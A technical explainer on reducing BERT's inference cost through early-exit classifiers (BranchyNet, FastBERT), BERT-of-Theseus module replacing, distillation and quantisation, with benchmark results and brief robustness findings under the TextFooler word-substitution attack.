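# Adaptive inference in BERT models: early exits, compression and slowdown attacks

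## Why BERT is expensive and two ways to make it cheaper

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. It converts a passage into numbers rather than writing text, and a small classifier on top turns those numbers into an answer, such as whether a film review is favourable. BERT uses the same amount of computation for every passage of a given length, however simple the passage is. Engineers can reduce this computation in two broad ways. They can replace the model with a smaller one for all inputs, or they can keep the model and stop processing easy inputs partway through, which is a form of adaptive inference. With adaptive inference, the amount of computation depends on the input, so whoever writes the input can affect it.

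### From text to class probabilities

BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The standard version, BERT-base, represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. In *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), that vector is the sum of three others: one for the token itself, one for its position in the text, and one for the sentence it belongs to, since many tasks compare two sentences. Every input starts with a special classification token, which has its own vector.

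The vectors then pass through 12 layers, which have the same design but separate parameters. Each layer has two parts. Self-attention mixes information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" comes out differently in a text about rivers and a text about loans. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. BERT is an encoder, which means its attention draws on the words to both sides of a position, whereas attention in a decoder, such as the text-generating model GPT, draws only on the words to the left. A BERT layer's output has the same shape as its input, so a classifier can attach to any layer, not only the last.

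Training has two stages. Devlin and colleagues first pre-trained the model on books and Wikipedia, where it learned to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from the text around them, and to tell whether one sentence followed another. Anyone can then fine-tune the model for a particular task on labelled examples, which took Devlin's team at most an hour per task on a single Cloud TPU, Google's accelerator. The classifier added for fine-tuning is tiny beside the 110 million parameters of BERT-base. It has 768 weights per class, which it multiplies by the final vector of the classification token to produce that class's score.

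The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a review scores 3 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", softmax gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. These probabilities express how strongly the classifier favours each class, not how often it is right.

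Most work on making BERT faster reports accuracy on GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. In SST-2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In MNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs, it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In RTE, which has only 2,500 training pairs, it decides whether or not one sentence implies another. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The overall GLUE score is an average over tasks. Devlin and colleagues left out one faulty task and reported 79.6 for BERT-base and 82.1 for the 24-layer BERT-large, against 75.1 for OpenAI's first GPT model.

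### What one answer costs

*FastBERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that BERT-base performs 21,785 million floating-point operations (FLOPs) to classify one input of 128 tokens. Each of the twelve layers takes about 1,810 million, roughly a third of it in self-attention and two thirds in the feed-forward network, so together the layers account for more than 99% of the total. The number of FLOPs is therefore almost exactly proportional to the number of layers.

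BERT does the same amount of arithmetic whatever the text means. Each layer multiplies matrices whose sizes depend on the number of tokens and the width of the vectors, so a two-word review padded to 128 tokens takes as many multiplications as a complicated, ironic one that fills them. *FastBERT* reports that BERT correctly classifies 99.3% of the entries in DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia descriptions, but only 65.5% of the texts in a set of Amazon reviews, and that it uses 21,785 million FLOPs per input on both.

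A single BERT query costs little. In *BERT Lost Patience*, Coalson, Ritter and colleagues put BERT at about 0.05 seconds per 100 tokens and $0.52 per million queries, against 6.71 seconds and $70 for XLM-RoBERTa XXL, a later encoder with 10.7 billion parameters. BERT becomes expensive when there are many queries and traffic is uneven. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese internet company Tencent, give the example of a shopping site whose holiday traffic is five to ten times that of a working day. If every request takes the same amount of computation, the operator has to keep enough servers for the holiday and leave many idle the rest of the year.

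Encoders such as BERT remain in heavy use. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025 alone from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) attributes most of all downloads there to encoders. Downloads are a better measure of how widely people use the models than of how much computation they spend on them. Encoders typically do jobs where the output is "a label, a span, or a retrieval score" (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists three such jobs in large language model systems: finding documents for a chatbot to draw on, filtering the text on which developers train new models, and scoring outputs during reinforcement learning. All three involve running an encoder over a great deal of text.

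Encoders have also improved. UltraBERT reaches 91.0 on GLUE, compared with the 84.7 that Weller and colleagues measured for the original BERT-base under a similar protocol. In their matched comparison, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion on MNLI, even after they had trained the decoder further with an encoder's objective. They also acknowledge that large decoders now top the leaderboards for tasks that encoders used to lead. An operator who cares only about accuracy may well choose a decoder. The main reason to choose an encoder is that it gives comparable accuracy with far less computation, so reducing that computation further is still worthwhile.

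### Inputs that do not need the whole network

If cost follows depth, it matters how many layers an input needs. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, measured this for image classifiers by attaching six exit classifiers to each of four standard networks. An exit classifier is a small classifier that can give the model's answer from an intermediate layer, and a network with several of them is a multi-exit model. The exits came after roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's computation. In one version of the experiment, Kaya and colleagues froze the original network and trained only the exit classifiers, so that its predictions could not change.

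On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 95% of the images did not need the full depth because an exit classifier had already labelled them correctly. The share was 81% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 69% on Tiny ImageNet, which has two hundred. Kaya and colleagues called this overthinking, by analogy with people who keep deliberating when a simple rule of thumb would have been enough.

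Stopping work on each image at its first correct answer would have cut average computation by 73%, 55% and 40% on the three collections, but no real system can do this because it would need to know the right answer already. A practical rule is to stop once the highest class probability passes a threshold. This still saved more than half the FLOPs on the two CIFAR collections and more than a quarter on Tiny ImageNet, mostly with little or no loss of accuracy.

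The extra layers sometimes did harm. One network, VGG-16, labelled 59% of the Tiny ImageNet images correctly at its last layer, but at least one of its seven classifiers, early or final, had the right label for 75% of them. Part of that gap is surely luck, because seven guesses are more likely to include the right label than one. Luck matters even more for text, where many tasks have only two classes and an exit classifier that guesses at random is right half the time.

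So the image results alone do not establish that BERT overthinks. Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence using Chinese book reviews. At a permissive setting of their system, 61% of the reviews left after the first of the twelve layers, and accuracy over the whole test set fell from 86.9% to 85.1%, a small loss for skipping eleven layers on most of the inputs.

Early exits were in use before the term "overthinking". *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) describes a design, first presented at a conference in 2016, that most later systems adapt. The paper credits an earlier system, Conditional Deep Learning, which added a linear classifier to each convolutional layer of an image network but did not train the classifiers together with the network. BranchyNet trains them together by minimising a weighted sum of the errors at all exits. An image then runs through the network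 to the first exit, where a classifier computes its softmax probabilities. If they are concentrated enough on one class, the network returns that class and stops. Otherwise the image continues to the next exit, and the last layer classifies any image that has not already exited.

The measure of concentration is entropy:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it is largest, at log N, when N classes share it equally. With two classes and natural logarithms, an even split gives 0.69, and the review with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 gives about 0.2. (The formula printed in *BranchyNet* lacks the minus sign, so every input would fall below a positive threshold and leave at the first exit. *DistrEE* (2025), on early exit across several devices, gives the formula correctly.) A low value means that the classifier strongly favours one class, but it may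 still be wrong. Every exit rule of this type therefore relies on confident early answers usually being correct. Kaya and colleagues cite earlier findings that softmax probabilities tend towards overconfidence.

In BranchyNet's tests, early exits sped up inference by an amount that varied with the task. Teerapittayanon and colleagues measured elapsed time, processing one image at a time. On handwritten digits, 94% of the images left LeNet, a small network, at its first exit, and the average time on an ordinary processor fell by a factor of 5.4 with no loss of accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 ran 1.9 times as fast, but 45% of the images still went through to the final exit, and accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

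### Changing the model once or deciding for each input

*Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) divides methods for making networks efficient into static and dynamic ones. Static compression produces a smaller model that runs the same computation on every input. Its methods include storing the parameters with fewer bits (quantisation), deleting those that contribute little (pruning), and training a compact model to replace the large one. Adaptive inference, the dynamic kind, decides how much to compute for each input when it arrives.

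Knowledge distillation has been the most popular static method for BERT. A large trained model, the teacher, processes the training texts, and a small one, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. These carry more information than the labels because they distinguish a review that the teacher rates at 0.6 to 0.4 from one it rates at 0.99 to 0.01, even if both have the same label.

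*BERT-of-Theseus* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is also static but uses no distillation loss. It swaps small replacement parts into the original model at random while the model trains on the task, until only replacements remain. This reduces the 12 layers to 6 and makes the model 1.94 times as fast, and the paper reports that it retains more than 98% of the original's performance. The smaller model needs about half as much computation as BERT, and the amount is just as predictable.

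Static compression has the advantage of being predictable, but hard inputs lose the same layers as easy ones. In Liu and colleagues' book-review test, BERT scored 86.9%, a distilled model with six layers scored 83.3%, and one with a single layer scored 77.4%. The operator of a fixed model also can't make it faster during a busy period such as the holidays without installing another model.

FastBERT is an adaptive model for text. It keeps all twelve layers, adds exit classifiers between them, and stops when the entropy at one of the classifiers falls below a threshold that the operator can change at any time. Coalson and colleagues say that multi-exit language models usually reduce computation by a factor of two to three without losing accuracy, but this is an average over a particular mix of inputs. A text that never satisfies the exit rule runs through the full network and all the exit classifiers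 as well. The two approaches can be combined, and Teerapittayanon and colleagues already suggested adding exits to a compressed network.

The networks in *Triple Wins* are adaptive too, but they classify images. Hu and colleagues also designed them to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. In text, the attacker replaces words or characters instead, and a limit on the change is harder to define.

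The standard defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer searches for alterations to the inputs that raise the model's error, then trains the model to classify both the altered and clean inputs correctly. The search slows training but adds no computation when the finished model is used. The model usually loses some accuracy on clean inputs. Hu and colleagues claim that networks with early exits can avoid this loss, matching or beating adversarially trained ordinary networks on both clean and altered images while using over 30% fewer FLOPs.

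## BERT-of-Theseus: replacing layers until a smaller model remains

A crude way to halve BERT's computation is to remove its last six layers and fine-tune the rest. When Xu and colleagues tried this, the average score on the GLUE development sets fell from 82.5 to 77.2. Their method, BERT-of-Theseus, starts from the same six remaining layers and uses the same labelled examples, but first trains those layers inside the original model, in random combinations, and averages 81.2. The name refers to an old philosophical puzzle about a ship whose owners eventually replace every part.

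### Training the small model inside the large one

Xu and colleagues first fine-tune a 12-layer BERT-base on the task. They divide this model, which they call the predecessor, into six modules of two consecutive layers and pair each module with a one-layer substitute. The substitutes begin as copies of the first six layers of BERT-base, so the substitute for layers 11 and 12 starts as layer 6. One layer can replace two because every BERT layer takes in and outputs vectors of the same shape.

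Training proceeds in batches of 32 texts. For each batch, the program makes a random draw for every module to decide whether the original or the substitute will process the texts:

yᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ · sccᵢ(yᵢ) + (1 − rᵢ) · prdᵢ(yᵢ), with rᵢ ~ Bernoulli(p)

Here yᵢ stands for the vectors that enter module i, prdᵢ for the original two-layer module and sccᵢ for its substitute (its "successor"). The Bernoulli variable rᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so one of the two terms is always zero. The only loss is the task's usual cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In this phase, training updates only the substitutes and keeps the original modules, the token vectors and the final classifier frozen.

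The probability of a swap rises as training goes on:

p = min(1, kt + b)

where t is the number of the training step, b is the starting probability and k sets how fast it grows. Suppose that b is 0.3 and that p should reach 1 at step 10,000, which makes k equal to 0.00007. At step 5,000, p is 0.65. Say the draw picks the substitutes for modules 1, 3, 4 and 6. The batch then runs through substitute 1, original layers 3 and 4, substitutes 3 and 4, original layers 9 and 10, and substitute 6, which makes eight layers in all. If this hybrid gives the correct label of a film review a probability of 0.7, the loss on that review is −log 0.7, or about 0.36.

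Backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first and computes how each weight affected the loss. It passes through original layers 3, 4, 9 and 10 without changing them and adjusts the four substitutes that replaced the other layers. Substitutes 2 and 5 were not used in this batch, so they don't change. A new random draw decides which substitutes are used in the next batch.

At the start of this schedule, the hybrid is mostly the old model, averaging 10.2 layers, and fewer than one batch in a thousand uses all six substitutes. From step 10,000 onwards, every batch uses all six, so the rest of training is ordinary fine-tuning of the final six-layer model. If p stays constant instead, this fine-tuning has to be a separate stage at the end.

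The schedule also affects the learning rate, the size of the adjustment at each step. A substitute used in a fraction p of the batches learns, on average, at p times the nominal rate, so its effective rate rises with p. Xu and colleagues note that this acts as a warm-up, a gradual start known to help models of this type train.

They also tested whether the rising schedule matters. With a constant p (they tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), scores were lower on all eight tasks. The drop was 6.7 points on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and 0.3 to 1.9 points on the others. A reversed schedule, in which the substitutes appear less and less often, scored even lower.

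### Why this is neither distillation nor adaptive inference

It is easy to take BERT-of-Theseus for a kind of knowledge distillation, since both use a large trained model to produce a small one. In distillation, though, the student trains on a sum of losses, typically

L = (1 − α) · L_task + α · L_distil

where L_distil measures how far the student's output probabilities are from the teacher's and α sets the balance. Some versions add more terms. BERT-PKD also compares the vectors inside the two models, and DistilBERT, which does its distillation during pre-training and not on the task, combines three losses. The developer has to choose these terms and weigh them against each other, often anew for each task.

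BERT-of-Theseus has no distillation loss (L_distil) comparing the small model's output with the large one's. The original model influences training through the gradients. Gradients reach a substitute low in the network through the original layers above it, so the substitute learns to produce vectors that those layers can use. In distillation, the teacher only supplies targets, and no gradient passes through it.

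A later test by some of the same researchers supports the distinction. *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely various compressed models reproduce the original's behaviour on MNLI. Its "probability loyalty" score is 1 − √D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. As percentages, a student trained on the distillation loss alone scored 89.5 and BERT-of-Theseus 82.5. Even the model with its top six layers cut off scored higher than BERT-of-Theseus, at 84.9. This fits poorly with the original paper's description, in which the substitutes learn to mimic the modules they replace. They learn to do the task alongside those modules, and the resulting model can assign its answers higher or lower probabilities than the original would.

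If compression shifts a model's probabilities, an early-exit rule's existing threshold can become useless, as Xu and colleagues note. Adding a distillation loss to module replacing raised its loyalty to 91.4, but the method then no longer has a single loss.

BERT-of-Theseus is also distinct from adaptive inference. The random draws happen only in training, and the finished model runs all six of its layers on every input. Xu and colleagues treat early exit as a different technique and suggest combining their method with PABEE, an early-exit system that some of them also worked on.

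### Results on GLUE

The comparison covers eight of the nine GLUE tasks. The development-set figures are medians of five runs, and the test-set figures come from the official GLUE server.

| Model | Layers | Average, development sets | Average, test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 82.5 | 80.0 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 6 | 81.2 | 78.6 |
| BERT-PKD | 6 | 79.2 | 77.0 |
| Plain distillation | 6 | 78.5 | 76.4 |
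| First six layers, fine-tuned | 6 | 77.2 | 75.6 |

(BERT-base scores 80.0 here and 79.6 in Devlin and colleagues' paper only because the two average the same task scores differently.)

The test sets give a fairer comparison than the development sets, because Xu and colleagues chose their training settings by development-set score. BERT-of-Theseus leads BERT-PKD by 1.6 points on the test sets, compared with 2.0 on the development sets. Xu and colleagues ran the three six-layer baselines themselves, except for some BERT-PKD test scores, which they took from the BERT-PKD paper. DistilBERT's development average of 76.5 comes from the DistilBERT paper. They acknowledge that it is not directly comparable, because DistilBERT learns from a large unlabelled corpus before any task-specific training.

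The drop in score varies by task. On the development sets, BERT-of-Theseus matches BERT-base on SST-2 and comes within 0.2 points on QQP, but it falls 3.2 points short on CoLA and 2.9 on RTE. CoLA accounts for about a third of its total lead over BERT-PKD. With a constant p, the eight scores average 79.5, barely above BERT-PKD's 79.2. Random swapping alone therefore does about as well as a good distillation method, and most of the rest of the lead comes from gradually increasing p.

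Even that lead may not be reliable. On MNLI's two test sets, the 2020 paper reports 82.4 and 82.1 for BERT-of-Theseus, against 81.5 and 81.0 for BERT-PKD. When Xu and colleagues ran both again in 2021, BERT-of-Theseus scored 81.8 and 80.7 and BERT-PKD scored 81.3 and 81.1, a tie with each ahead on one test set. The later test used a starting probability of 0.5, outside the range they had searched in 2020, which may explain the drop. If so, the method needs more tuning than one would expect from its single loss.

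The six-layer model's 1.94-fold speedup over BERT-base is presumably in elapsed time, because halving the layers cuts FLOPs almost exactly in half, which would give a figure closer to 2. The four-layer version is 2.82 times as fast as BERT-base, with a development average of 77.2, and the three-layer version is 3.66 times as fast, with an average of 74.1. All three speedups are consistent with a fixed overhead of about 3% of BERT-base's running time. The six-layer model has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million. The parameter count falls by less than the running time because the table of token vectors keeps its full size.

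Training takes at most 20 hours per task on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor, and under 30 minutes on a small dataset, compared with 720 GPU hours for DistilBERT. However, the 20 hours seem to describe one run, and the search covered sixteen combinations of settings. The developer also has to fine-tune a full BERT for each task first. To spare others that work, Xu and colleagues released a model compressed on MNLI, which users can fine-tune directly for other tasks. It scored 70.1 on RTE, higher than the model compressed on RTE itself, probably because the two tasks are very similar and RTE has so few examples.

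### Module replacing on newer models

Mikaelyan, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaLLM*, applied module replacing to text-generating models, and believe they were the first to do so. They compressed Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2 by letting several layers share one layer's weights, each with a small trained correction. They kept BERT-of-Theseus's random draws and rising replacement probability, but replaced deeper layers sooner and added a distillation loss. A Phi model with 12% fewer parameters averaged 0.59 on five benchmarks, compared with 0.66 for the original. The method saves storage but not computation, because every layer still runs.

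Mikaelyan and colleagues conclude that swapping makes training converge faster than distillation alone, but their evidence is mixed. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On one dataset, two passes with swapping gave a lower perplexity (3.34) than five passes without it (3.42). On the other, two passes with swapping gave a higher perplexity (7.49) than four passes without it (7.24).

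The random draw itself has drawn criticism. In the 2020 paper it counts as an advantage, since noise in training can keep a model from memorising its examples. Bradbury, Kasanagottu and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Continuous Replacement*, treat it as a cost. If a is the gradient that a substitute would receive when it takes part, the variance of what it actually receives is

p · Var(a) + p(1 − p) · ‖E[a]‖²

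The second term comes entirely from the draw and is largest when p is one half. Bradbury and colleagues remove it by running both the original and the substitute and blending their outputs, with a weight that shifts steadily from the first to the second. In their test on an image model, blending reached a given accuracy sooner, but all the methods finished at roughly 78 to 80%. This suggests that the noise slows training more than it lowers final accuracy, but the test used one small model, trained once per method, and its substitutes were randomly initialised attention blocks, whereas those of BERT-of-Theseus start as working BERT layers.

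More recent projects also replace a model's parts gradually, but they don't choose the parts at random or rely on the task loss alone. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) replaces parts of a network in stages, even with parts of a different kind, and trains each replacement to match the original's internal activations. *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026) converts the attention layers of the language models SmolLM2 and Qwen3.5 one at a time, and restores the last accepted version if a new layer does too much damage. *LinMorph* (2026) replaces attention in a video generator in sets of seven, fourteen and then twenty-one blocks. During those stages it trains only on a distillation loss, whereas BERT-of-Theseus trains only on the task loss. *From Layers to Submodules* (2026) fits small approximations to selected parts of a language model and leaves the other weights unchanged.

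### A fixed cost, and accuracy under attack

Like any static model, the six-layer BERT runs every input, easy or hard, through all its layers, so no choice of words can make it do more arithmetic for a text of a given length. An attacker can still send longer texts, or more of them, but the operator can limit both without examining their content.

Attackers can still change a compressed model's answers. Xu and colleagues tested their compressed models with TextFooler, a black-box attack that swaps words in an input and queries the model until the label changes, without access to its parameters. On MNLI, the full BERT's accuracy fell from about 84% to 8.1%. Under the same attack, BERT-of-Theseus scored 8.3%, BERT-PKD 6.4%, DistilBERT 5.9% and the truncated model 4.4%. Module replacing therefore preserved BERT's slight resistance, and the distilled models lost some of it, but all of the models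 gave wrong answers on more than nine inputs in ten.

Storing the weights of a finished BERT in 8 bits stood out among the static methods Xu and colleagues tested. Accuracy under attack was 40.2%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by about three to four points. They suggest that the rounding acts as a regulariser, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. A short round of further fine-tuning brought accuracy under attack back down to 7.1%. Combining module replacing, a distillation loss and 8-bit storage, in that order, gave a model 3.6 times as fast as BERT in elapsed time, with 80.2% accuracy on clean inputs and 36.5% under attack.

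*The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (2024) found an effect in the same direction with three attacks and different datasets, though it was apparently weaker for DistilBERT than for BERT. However, TextFooler is an off-the-shelf program, and a search designed around the rounding might do better against an 8-bit model.

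## FastBERT: exit classifiers trained by the model itself

BERT-of-Theseus removes half of the layers for every text. FastBERT, which Liu and colleagues presented at ACL in July 2020, keeps all twelve and lets a text exit after any of them. This works only if the exit classifiers are accurate, and a classifier on the first layer can draw on much less of the model's computation than one on the last. Liu and colleagues therefore use the finished model to train its own exit classifiers, a method they call self-distillation.

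### A classifier after every layer

FastBERT's backbone is an ordinary 12-layer BERT-base with a classifier on top, which Liu and colleagues call the teacher. Each of the first eleven layers also has an exit classifier, which they call a student. All twelve classifiers have the same design.

FastBERT's exit classifiers are larger than the classifier BERT normally uses. Each one first shrinks the vector at every position from 768 numbers to 128. A small self-attention step then mixes information between positions, another transformation keeps the width at 128, and a last one produces a score for each class, which softmax turns into probabilities. Liu and colleagues argue that a simpler classifier might be less accurate and that a heavy attention module would be too slow. However, they measured only how much computation this design takes and did not compare the design with a simpler one.

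On an input of 128 tokens, one classifier takes 46 million FLOPs, compared with about 1,810 million for a BERT layer. Shrinking the vectors accounts for 25.1 million of those 46, self-attention for 16.8 million and the next transformation for 4.2 million. A text that leaves after layer k has passed through k layers and k classifiers, so it costs

C(k) = k × (1,810 + 46) = 1,856k million FLOPs

BERT needs 21,785 million operations to process a text. FastBERT needs 11.7 times less computation if the text leaves after the first layer, which is the most it can save. (The paper's abstract rounds this up to 12.) A text that leaves at the eleventh and last student needs 6% less computation than in BERT, and one that never satisfies the exit rule needs about 2% more.

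Unlike BERT-of-Theseus, FastBERT saves computation but not memory. All of BERT must stay loaded, and the eleven students add about two million parameters.

### How the teacher trains the students

Training starts from an existing pre-trained model, which avoids repeating the expensive pre-training. Liu and colleagues loaded Google's published BERT parameters, but any model with the same structure would work.

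The developer then fine-tunes the backbone and the teacher together on labelled examples of the task. Liu and colleagues made three passes through the training set at a learning rate of 0.00002 and kept the version with the best accuracy. This stage does not train the students. It produces a fine-tuned BERT with an unusually large classifier.

In the last stage, the developer freezes the backbone and the teacher and trains only the students, for five passes at a learning rate ten times higher. Each training text runs through all twelve layers. The teacher produces a set of class probabilities pₜ, each student produces its own set pₛ, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

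D(pₛ, pₜ) = Σⱼ pₛ(j) · log( pₛ(j) / pₜ(j) )

The sum runs over the classes. The divergence is zero if the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, and positive otherwise. The training loss adds up the divergences of all eleven students:

L = D(pₛ₁, pₜ) + D(pₛ₂, pₜ) + … + D(pₛ₁₁, pₜ)

Suppose the teacher gives a film review probabilities of 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". If the student at layer 2 gives 0.7 and 0.3, its divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. If the student at layer 8 gives 0.85 and 0.15, its divergence is about 0.01. Training on this review therefore changes the layer-2 student more.

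Because everything else stays frozen, each term in the sum affects only one student, and training the students cannot lower the teacher's accuracy. In BranchyNet, by contrast, all the exits influence the shared layers, so improving one exit can make another worse. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) calls the two approaches separate and joint training, and mentions a third, BERxiT, which alternates between them.

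Freezing the backbone also has a drawback, because the students can't change the early layers they depend on. Fine-tuning has adjusted those layers to be useful to the later ones, not to a classifier attached directly to them. Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, compared training strategies over a range of networks and datasets. Both separate and joint training did worse than a mixed strategy, which trains the backbone first and then the whole network with its exits. FastBERT skips the second step, so it could probably perform somewhat better with the same amount of computation.

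The loss contains no labels, and the teacher can produce probabilities for any text, so an operator could train the students on its own past traffic without paying anyone to label it. However, more text only makes the students match the teacher more closely, including where the teacher is wrong. The commands that Liu and colleagues published with their code use only the labelled training file, so their results apparently don't depend on extra text.

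The order of the two distributions in the loss also matters. Distillation usually weights the logarithms by the teacher's probabilities, but FastBERT's formula weights them by the student's. Suppose the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and a student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. FastBERT's loss is then 0.64, whereas the usual order would give 1.61. If the teacher's and student's probabilities are swapped, FastBERT's loss is 1.61 and the usual order would give 0.64. FastBERT's formula therefore penalizes a student more for being uncertain when the teacher is confident than for being confident when the teacher is uncertain. This should encourage early exits, including some that are too early, but the paper does not test the usual order.

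### The exit rule

At each student, FastBERT computes the same entropy as BranchyNet but divides it by its maximum, log N:

U(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

Liu and colleagues call the result, which lies between 0 and 1, the uncertainty. A text leaves at the first student whose uncertainty is below a threshold. They call this threshold Speed, and raising it lets more texts leave early.

With two classes, log N is 0.693. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.325, so the uncertainty is 0.47. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.056 and an uncertainty of 0.08. At a Speed of 0.1, only a text with the second set of probabilities would exit, while at 0.5 a text with either set would.

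Suppose the model processes a review at Speed 0.1, and the first three student classifiers assign probabilities of 0.80, 0.93 and 0.99 to "positive". The uncertainties are 0.72, 0.37 and 0.08, so the review exits after the third layer. This takes 5,568 million FLOPs, about a quarter of what BERT would use. At Speed 0.5, the review would exit after the second layer.

In a two-class task, a limit on uncertainty is equivalent to a minimum for the higher of the two class probabilities, the rule Kaya and colleagues used for images. That minimum is 0.987 at Speed 0.1, 0.89 at Speed 0.5 and 0.76 at Speed 0.8, so a higher Speed accepts less confident answers.

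Dividing by log N puts tasks with different numbers of classes on the same scale, but the same threshold can still correspond to different probabilities for the top class. If a classifier gives one class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, the uncertainty is 0.47 with two classes and 0.29 with five.

One threshold applies to all the students. DeeBERT, another early-exit BERT, also uses entropy, while PABEE waits until several classifiers in a row agree.

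### Results on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues tested FastBERT on six Chinese and six English datasets, comparing it with BERT and with six-, three- and one-layer versions of DistilBERT. They trained the two smaller versions themselves. They measured all speedups in FLOPs, averaged over the test texts. The savings in elapsed time also depend on the hardware and on how the operator batches the texts.

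These are the Chinese results, with accuracy in per cent and the speedup over BERT in brackets:

| Dataset | BERT | Speed 0.1 | Speed 0.5 | Speed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | 95.25 | 95.25 (2.02×) | 92.00 (6.82×) | 89.75 (9.40×) |
| Book Review | 86.88 | 86.88 (1.60×) | 86.64 (4.21×) | 85.14 (7.23×) |
| Shopping Review | 96.84 | 96.79 (4.45×) | 96.42 (8.65×) | 95.72 (10.04×) |
| LCQMC | 86.68 | 86.59 (1.68×) | 84.05 (3.42×) | 77.45 (6.57×) |
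| Weibo | 97.69 | 97.71 (5.90×) | 97.72 (6.51×) | 97.69 (10.09×) |
| THUCNews | 96.71 | 96.71 (6.05×) | 95.64 (11.00×) | 94.97 (11.74×) |

At Speed 0.1, FastBERT stays within 0.1 points of BERT on all six datasets. At higher settings, the results depend heavily on the dataset. On Weibo, a set of microblog posts, FastBERT uses a tenth of BERT's computation with no loss in accuracy, but on LCQMC it loses more than nine points while reducing computation by less.

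LCQMC is the only one of the six datasets in which the model must compare two sentences, and one or two layers may be too few for that. The one-layer DistilBERT scored only 71.34% on it, while the three-layer version scored 84.07%. At Speed 0.8, FastBERT used an average of 1.8 layers per LCQMC input. The three-layer DistilBERT is a better choice here than FastBERT at Speed 0.5, because it has practically the same accuracy and a larger speedup (4.01 times against 3.42).

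The 11.74 figure for THUCNews, a set of news articles, is the maximum saving. Almost every article must have exited at the first student classifier, so FastBERT was in effect a one-layer model that no longer adapted to each article. Its accuracy was still 94.97%, compared with 91.13% for the one-layer DistilBERT.

The speedup varies even more across the English datasets. At Speed 0.1, FastBERT was 10.57 times as fast as BERT on DBpedia, 3.62 times on AG News and 3.26 times on Yelp.P, where the model labels reviews as positive or negative. On Yahoo it was only 1.30 times as fast. It was barely faster than BERT on the two review datasets with five classes, at 1.05 times on Yelp.F and 1.03 times on Amazon, where the average review went through 11.3 of the 12 layers.

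The DistilBERT results suggest that five-class reviews do not need the whole network. On the Amazon reviews, BERT scored 65.50% and a three-layer DistilBERT 63.84%, so the extra layers added little accuracy. The difficulty is more likely in the labels. A review can fall between four stars and five, and a classifier that divides its probability between them will have high uncertainty at any depth. FastBERT's exit rule sends such a review to the next layer whether or not the later layers can classify it any better.

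Liu and colleagues summarise the results at Speed 0.1 as a speedup of 2 to 5 times on most datasets without loss of accuracy. However, only four of the twelve speedups fall in that range, while five are below it and three are above. If an operator received equal numbers of texts from all twelve datasets, the overall speedup would be about 2.1 times. The same threshold can give a saving of 3% or 90%, so an operator has to measure the saving on its own traffic.

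The depth at which texts leave also changes unevenly with the threshold. On Book Review, the average text runs through 7.3 layers at Speed 0.1, 2.8 at Speed 0.5 and 1.6 at Speed 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 saves 4.5 layers per text and lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 saves only another 1.2 layers and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. At Speed 0.8, 61% of the reviews leave after the first layer, so the others must average only about 2.6 layers, and hardly any reach the upper half of the network. Liu and colleagues list a more even relation between the threshold and the speedup as future work.

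The amount of distillation also affects speed and accuracy. On their code page, Liu and colleagues report results for Book Review at Speed 0.5 after each pass through the training data. After one pass, accuracy was 86.98% with a speedup of 3.5. After three, the speedup rose to 4.2 and accuracy fell to 86.64%, and two more passes changed neither figure. Most of the speedup therefore comes from the first pass. Later passes made the students more confident, since more reviews fell below the same threshold, but not more accurate.

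On AG News, FastBERT at Speed 0.5 reached 93.14% accuracy with a speedup of 10.3, compared with BERT's 94.47% accuracy. The published command for this dataset also uses the test file as the development file, so the best fine-tuned version may have been chosen using the test texts. BERT and FastBERT share that fine-tuned backbone, so this probably inflates both accuracies equally.

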